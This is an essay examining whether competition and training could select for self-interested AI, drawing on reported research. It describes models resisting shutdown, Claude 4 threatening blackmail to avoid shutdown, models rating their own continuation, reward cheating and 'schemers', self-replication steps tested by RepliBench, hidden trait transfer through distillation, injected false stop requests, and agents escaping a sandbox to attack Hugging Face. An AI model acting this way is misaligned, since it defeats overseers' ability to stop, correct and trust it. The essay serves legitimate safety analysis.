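Müller, Steels and Szathmáry rely on a different kind of competition, between AI systems and people for the same resources. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, they argue that AI and people already share energy, computing power and data, and that an AI able to copy itself efficiently would sooner or later divert resources vital to human survival. Like an invasive plant, it could displace others without being hostile to them. In terms of the detection model, it would need income or resources that people could not cut off. The magazine Stuff reports that they also suggest a language model could predict what abilities it needs to copy itself and survive, and then find code that provides them.

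Müller and colleagues add in their July 2026 reply to Boudry that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training, and that this leverage could help them gain the ability to copy themselves. They don't claim to know how soon this might happen, but appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further and argue that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. But people can't tell whether a measure is cost-effective without some idea of how likely the danger is and how much the measure would reduce it, which is much the same reason Cowen wanted a model.

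Two other biologists, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, propose that people and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*. They compare this to the ancient fusion of two microbes that gave rise to complex cells. Selection would then act on the pair, as the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) explains. An AI that harmed its human partner would reduce its chances of having successors, so selection would favour AI that helped people even if no customer or inspector was watching.

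Heavy dependence on AI would not be enough to create such an individual. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) distinguishes changes in how a species stores and transmits information from changes that also produce a new unit of selection. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) considers three routes. In the first, AI systems might shape human evolution for a long time without reproducing, which broadly describes today's language models. In the second, they might form their own lineages and enter partnerships with people. In the third, parents might pass AI on to their children as part of how people develop. Only the second and third routes could produce a joint individual, because that requires people and AI to reproduce as a unit.

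Today's AI products don't spread that way. One company's model can reach millions of households within days, and its success doesn't depend on how many children those households have. A family also takes decades to produce a new generation, while AI developers release new models every few months. Selection among human-AI pairs would therefore be far too slow to counteract selection among the AI systems, unless people deliberately tied each AI's future to that of the people it served.

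A merger could also preserve people and protect them from selfish AI without leaving them in charge. Rainey notes that independent organisms give up much of their autonomy when they become parts of a larger one. Mitochondria, which descend from one of the two ancient microbes, now supply energy inside almost every complex cell. They have been extremely successful, but they can't leave, and the cell controls most of what they do.

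Rainey also describes how a few cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish have escaped the animals they arose in and become contagious. Their cells now pass from one animal to another and evolve as separate lineages that harm their hosts. These cases are rare, but they show that a part that has long served a larger whole may stop doing so once it can spread by itself. An escaped AI would start at a disadvantage compared with these tumours, because cancer cells inherit the machinery for copying themselves, whereas an AI system needs computers and electricity, which people can withhold if they know where it is running.

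## How far present AI systems meet the conditions for selection

In a loose sense, AI systems easily meet the Lewontin conditions of variation, inheritance and differences in spread. The selection argument depends on these conditions holding specifically for a system's tendency to protect itself or gather resources.

### Variation: some models are harder to stop than others

Researchers usually test for self-protection by telling a model to stop. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and had them run a command to get each one. Partway through, each model was warned that running the command again would start a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, for instance by disabling the script.

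The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026). An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers wrote that shutdown had priority over every other instruction. Thorstad thinks most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

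Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simple explanation for the high rates. The models had been told to solve the maths problems and warned that they would soon be unable to, but nobody had told them which mattered more. The team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter standard. A model complied only if its very next action was to run the command, so even a quick look at a file first counted as a failure.

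| What the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied, in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (no mention of shutdown in advance) | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and you must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown has priority over everything else, so keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, but you will also be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |

o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with the last two versions, in 500 trials each. When the shutdown came only after the model had submitted its answers, all three models complied every time. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it sometimes mistook the shutdown message for part of the puzzle.

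In the comments on the post, one reader objects that this is exactly what instrumental convergence predicts. In this reader's view, the model resisted shutdown because it would have been unable to finish its task, and it gave way only because it currently gives more weight to explicit instructions. The reader adds that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful subgoal that a cleverer model might find. Another participant replies that resisting shutdown to finish one task is different from seeking to survive in general, and that the experiment is evidence only of the first.

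Whether an agent resists shutdown only to finish its work matters for selection. Such an agent has no reason to resist once the work is done, so it wouldn't compete for data centres between jobs. The persistence that customers pay for could still make it slow to stop.

A perfect score in 1,000 trials doesn't rule out rare refusals, but selection couldn't act on them, because they would come from chance differences between runs of the same model. A copy of an agent that happened to refuse would be no more likely to refuse than any other copy. Selection can accumulate only lasting differences in weights, instructions or memory.

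Thorstad also discusses an experiment that ambiguity explains less well, because the model was not confused about which of two orders to follow. Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. However, a single staged story can't show how often the model would do such a thing.

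In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in more ordinary situations. They took recordings of AI agents doing programming work, cut each one short, inserted a request to stop, and looked at what a model would do next. A real agent has reason to distrust such a request, because a hacker might have sent it, so the researchers gave the models a tool that checked the sender's digital signature. They ran 63,000 of these tests across seven models.

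The table gives results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that an agent performs by typing commands. For the last column, the researchers hid a false stop request in a file or database that the agent had to read, so the agent was wrong to stop.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped by a false request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
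| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

The models differ widely, which gives selection variation to act on. The last column also suggests how selection might favour resistance even when buyers have innocent reasons for their choices. A bank worried about hackers might well prefer Fable 5, which fell for one false request, to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which fell for 26. But Fable 5 also ignored nearly a quarter of genuine requests when there was no signature check, though it obeyed all of them when there was one. A modest piece of engineering can therefore let customers choose a model that resists false requests without also getting one that resists genuine requests.

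Some models continued even after the tool confirmed that the request was genuine. In recorded sessions with real developers, this happened in 61% of the failures, though failures made up only 1.4% of all responses. The most common explanation in these cases was that the task came first. Kimi K3 treated a warning that it had nearly used up its budget, followed by an order to stop, as a reason to work faster. Biyani and colleagues note that a model that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score on their test. They also tested only goals that users had given the models, and a model with a goal of its own might resist more.

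Another kind of test measures whether a model favours itself when nobody has ordered it to stop. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) told each model that it was a system already in use and that a slightly better one might replace it, then asked which system to choose. They asked again with the same figures, but told the model that it was the replacement. Their self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 such scenarios in which the model recommended both keeping the old system when told it was the one in use and installing the new system when told it was the replacement. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast, and 13 of the 23 models scored above 40%.

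Calling this behaviour "self-preservation" overstates it, because the model argued for whichever system it was assigned to play, old or new, and was not really either of them. The bias grew when the researchers described the two systems as competitors and shrank when they described the new system as a continuation of the old one. A competitive setting may therefore bring out partisan behaviour in these models, which is some support for Hinton, but the models favoured the side their role gave them, and a few words of text could reverse that role.

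### Inheritance: copies, new versions and distillation

Exact copies of a model inherit all of its traits, including any tendency to be slow to stop, so most evolutionary change would have to come from new versions. These can differ sharply from the old ones.

Migliarini and colleagues tested three OpenAI chat models and found self-preservation rates of 32% for GPT-5, 20% for GPT-5.1 and 61% for GPT-5.2. They also tested two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B that share a base model. The ordinary version scored 77%, and the one trained to reason at length before answering scored 33%. In the Price equation, the transmission term for this trait is very large, and at the next release it could as easily be negative as positive. If competition between products raised the average rate by one percentage point a year, the 41-point rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 would equal 41 years of selection.

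Developers can also train a model to value self-preservation deliberately. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on examples of an AI treating its continued operation as worth preserving. In later conversations about replacement and shutdown, the models argued that something would be lost, such as their knowledge of the user or their unfinished work. One conversation that scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation contained clear pleading but no refusal or deception. The trait carried over from the training examples to new situations, which is a form of inheritance, but people chose the examples.

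Inheritance can also happen without anyone choosing it. Companies often train a model on the answers of another, a method called distillation, to make a cheaper version of a large model or to pass abilities on to the next generation. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that this can transmit traits through data that seem to have nothing to do with them. The experiment has four steps:

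1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction about cats, on the remaining numbers.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

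The proposed explanation depends on the two models' shared starting point. The instruction about cats slightly changes how likely the teacher is to produce particular numbers. Training changes the student's weights so that it tends to produce the same numbers, and because the two models work the same way inside, this also makes their other answers more alike. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that misalignment can pass from teacher to student this way too, even after researchers filter out every visible trace of it.

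Researchers disagree about how often this happens outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect only with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended heavily on the text at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when the opening instruction identified it as ChatGPT, as in training. When the instruction correctly identified it as Qwen, the figure fell to 1%, below the 9% for a model without this training.

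*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its experiments produced subliminal learning without LoRA, and between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. Both sets of results may hold for the models they cover, since nobody yet knows why some traits pass between models and others don't.

The copying is also inexact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied 30 favourite colours and found that a teacher's preference can reappear in the student as a preference for a similar colour. Selection can still occur, because it requires only that generations resemble each other.

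This work matters to the selection argument mainly because it shows a limit on people's control over what new models inherit. A company might distil an older model for its programming skill and also get its reluctance to be shut down, and a filter that searched the training data for sentences about shutdown would find nothing. But the company would still have chosen the older model for its programming skill, so hidden inheritance helps a trait survive from one model to the next without giving it an advantage over other traits.

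In all these cases people make the copies. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how close AI systems are to making their own. Its RepliBench tests, published in 2025, divide the job into four parts: getting money and computing power, stealing the model's weights, installing them on another computer, and keeping them running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine groups on the hardest versions. The models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

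By December 2025 the institute was reporting success rates above 60% for two models. It added that an attempt would be unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and that no model had tried to copy itself spontaneously. An attempt requires all four parts to work together, and a model that managed each part 60% of the time would complete all four only about 13% of the time if the chances were independent. A single escape also wouldn't be enough for evolution, since each copy would have to produce more than one lasting copy, on average, before somebody deleted it. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the institute's reassurance is now more out of date than the reasons for it.

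### Differences in spread: what makes a model last

Few customers ever find out how a model reacts to shutdown, so they can hardly choose one on that basis. Self-protection would have to spread alongside a trait they do notice, such as ability. Migliarini and colleagues also list each model's score on a test of difficult science questions, which allows a rough check. Across the 23 models, the correlation between that score and the self-preservation rate is about −0.2, too small to distinguish from zero with so few models. Buyers who chose the most capable model would therefore not be spreading self-preservation bias.

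Attachment is easier for users to notice. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, and soon afterwards OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer.

This is probably the best real example of selection for a trait that makes people attached to an AI. GPT-4o differed from GPT-5 in its manner, stayed available partly because of it, and passed some of it on to its successor. Each of the Lewontin conditions therefore holds for at least one round. The case also fits Hendrycks's sense of "selfish" if the attachment was bad for users, which must have varied from person to person.

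OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because users wanted it, complained publicly and paid for it. The model did nothing to arrange its own return. OpenAI also remained free to change its mind. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. In April 2025 it had also withdrawn an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI traced part of that problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users' approval had selected for flattery, as Hendrycks would predict, but the company noticed and reversed it.

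Hendrycks would reply that companies can make such reversals only when little depends on them, and that safety promises will weaken as competition grows. For example, Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It changed the policy in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

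Later that year OpenAI held back despite competition. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. The Associated Press reported a further pause in September. At the end of that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

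Shelving that model was a clear case of artificial selection, because OpenAI withheld a variant that was hard to control even though it was in a race and had already planned the release. The two companies' decisions are compatible. Anthropic was weakening a promise about dangers that might arise, whereas OpenAI was reacting to behaviour it had already seen. Competition may erode caution about possible dangers much sooner than caution about observed ones. That would still be a serious weakness if a model could hide dangerous behaviour until after its release.

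A model may also spread even if its developer refuses to release it. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Christiano's worry that the leading laboratories have weak security, so a very powerful system held back for safety reasons might leak or be stolen. A thief would then decide how widely it spread.

### Training as a selection process

Products compete over months or years, but training selects among ways of behaving thousands of times a day. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, based their "behavioural selection model" on this selection during training. They start from the principle that an AI will tend to have motives and habits of thought that make it behave in ways that cause training to reinforce those motives and habits.

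Very different motives can pass this test. Suppose a coding agent earns points when its program passes a set of checks. One version of the agent aims to write good programs, and another aims to earn points. A third has an unrelated aim, such as controlling a data centre, and expects that a high score will get it released. All three write programs that pass, so they earn the same points. Which motive the agent ends up with therefore depends on other things, such as which one training happens to produce first.

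Mallen and Shlegeris call agents of the second type "fitness-seekers" and agents of the third type "schemers". In the discussion of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, one participant expects a fitness-seeker to keep behaving after deployment much as it did in training, with bad preferences that are limited in scope and time, but regards a schemer as close to the worst case. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, concedes that the model leaves out an important possibility, that an AI may think about its own motives and change them.

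In this kind of selection, habits inside one network compete, and training weakens the losers. No AI has to beat another, so the comparison with warring chimpanzees doesn't apply. Selection between whole models comes later, when developers compare several finished candidates. MeteoWeb's *Il rischio di un controllo da parte dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) summarises Christiano's view that the models developers keep and release are the ones that have learned to maximise their score.

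Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, developed this view in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In the published version, Christiano and Wiblin say that present methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising cheating can make things worse, because developers can penalise only the cheating they detect, and models sometimes learn to be harder to catch instead of honest. Christiano thinks that if developers built AI as fast and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50%, though he stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion.

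In this account, training spreads a desire for high scores, which differs from self-interest in Hinton's sense. A model that wants a high score on today's task has reason to resist a shutdown that would spoil the score, but not one that comes afterwards, much like the models in DeepMind's test. A model that wanted to keep earning scores indefinitely would be more like Hinton's chatbots, because it would need to keep running and to control whatever did the scoring.

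An experiment at Anthropic suggests that a model's desire to score well can remain narrow. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude, nicknamed "Hacker Opus", on the worst-designed automatically graded tasks they could find. The model learned to cheat readily. But when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, or tried to persuade it to escape to the internet, it refused as firmly as the normal model did. It complied when the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a visible grader in its environment.

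Earlier work had suggested the opposite. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it began to behave immorally in general, recommending theft and naming Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Selecting for one bad habit can therefore produce only that habit or many others too, and researchers can't yet predict which. Even a confined habit is a concern, because a company that wants an agent to work hard has good reason to tell it that someone is scoring its work.

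### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Hundreds of them cooperated. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and judged that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the program that scored them worked.

The agents weren't rivals, though people who expect AI systems to evolve self-interest might see this as the beginning of it. In Hinton's example, one chatbot takes data centres at another's expense, whereas these agents shared what they found and worked towards the same end, as one would expect from many copies of similar models with similar tasks. Nothing suggests that the more self-interested agents gained at the expense of the less self-interested, or that those which joined the attack left more successors than those which didn't. OpenAI responded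 by containing the agents and tightening its controls, so joining the attack probably reduced their fitness.

The incident fits the account of training as selection much better. Developers had rewarded models for high scores, and the agents went to remarkable lengths to get one. The result would have been worse if OpenAI had used the scores from that test to train the next model, because training would then have selected for successful cheating in that model.

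Cooperation among AI agents should also not reassure somebody worried about loss of control, because a thousand agents that work together are harder to manage than a thousand that fight one another. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* quotes Christiano as saying that this and similar events caused "very small-scale harms". According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), he worries about what the same kind of failure would do with the AI systems of 2028, which might come to see people as the main obstacle to their plans. That danger could arise without competition among the AIs.

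### Whether self-interest has spread by outcompeting anything

No observed population of AI systems shows self-interest spreading because it outcompeted the alternatives. Selection in simulated markets has produced careless agents, GPT-4o stayed available for a few extra months because users liked its warmth, and training has made cheating more common within models. But in these cases, no system spread or lasted longer because it favoured its own survival.

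This may partly be because researchers measure how models behave at shutdown and market analysts measure how much people use them, but nobody has studied the connection between the two, which is what the selection argument is about. A study would have to separate changes in the models' behavior from changes in how much each model is used. In the *ShutdownMod* sessions with real developers, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop in 6.1% of tests, Kimi K3 in 1.8%, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 1.7%, and the other four models in none. If all seven had equal shares of the market, the average weighted by use would be 1.4%. If Qwen's use then doubled while the others' stayed the same, the average would rise to 2.0%, although no model had changed.

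That whole increase would be part of the selection term in the Price equation. But Qwen would most likely have succeeded because anyone can download it and run it cheaply. To show that resistance itself was spreading, a researcher would have to compare models of similar price and ability, and find that those that were harder to stop stayed in use longer and that later developers built on them more often.
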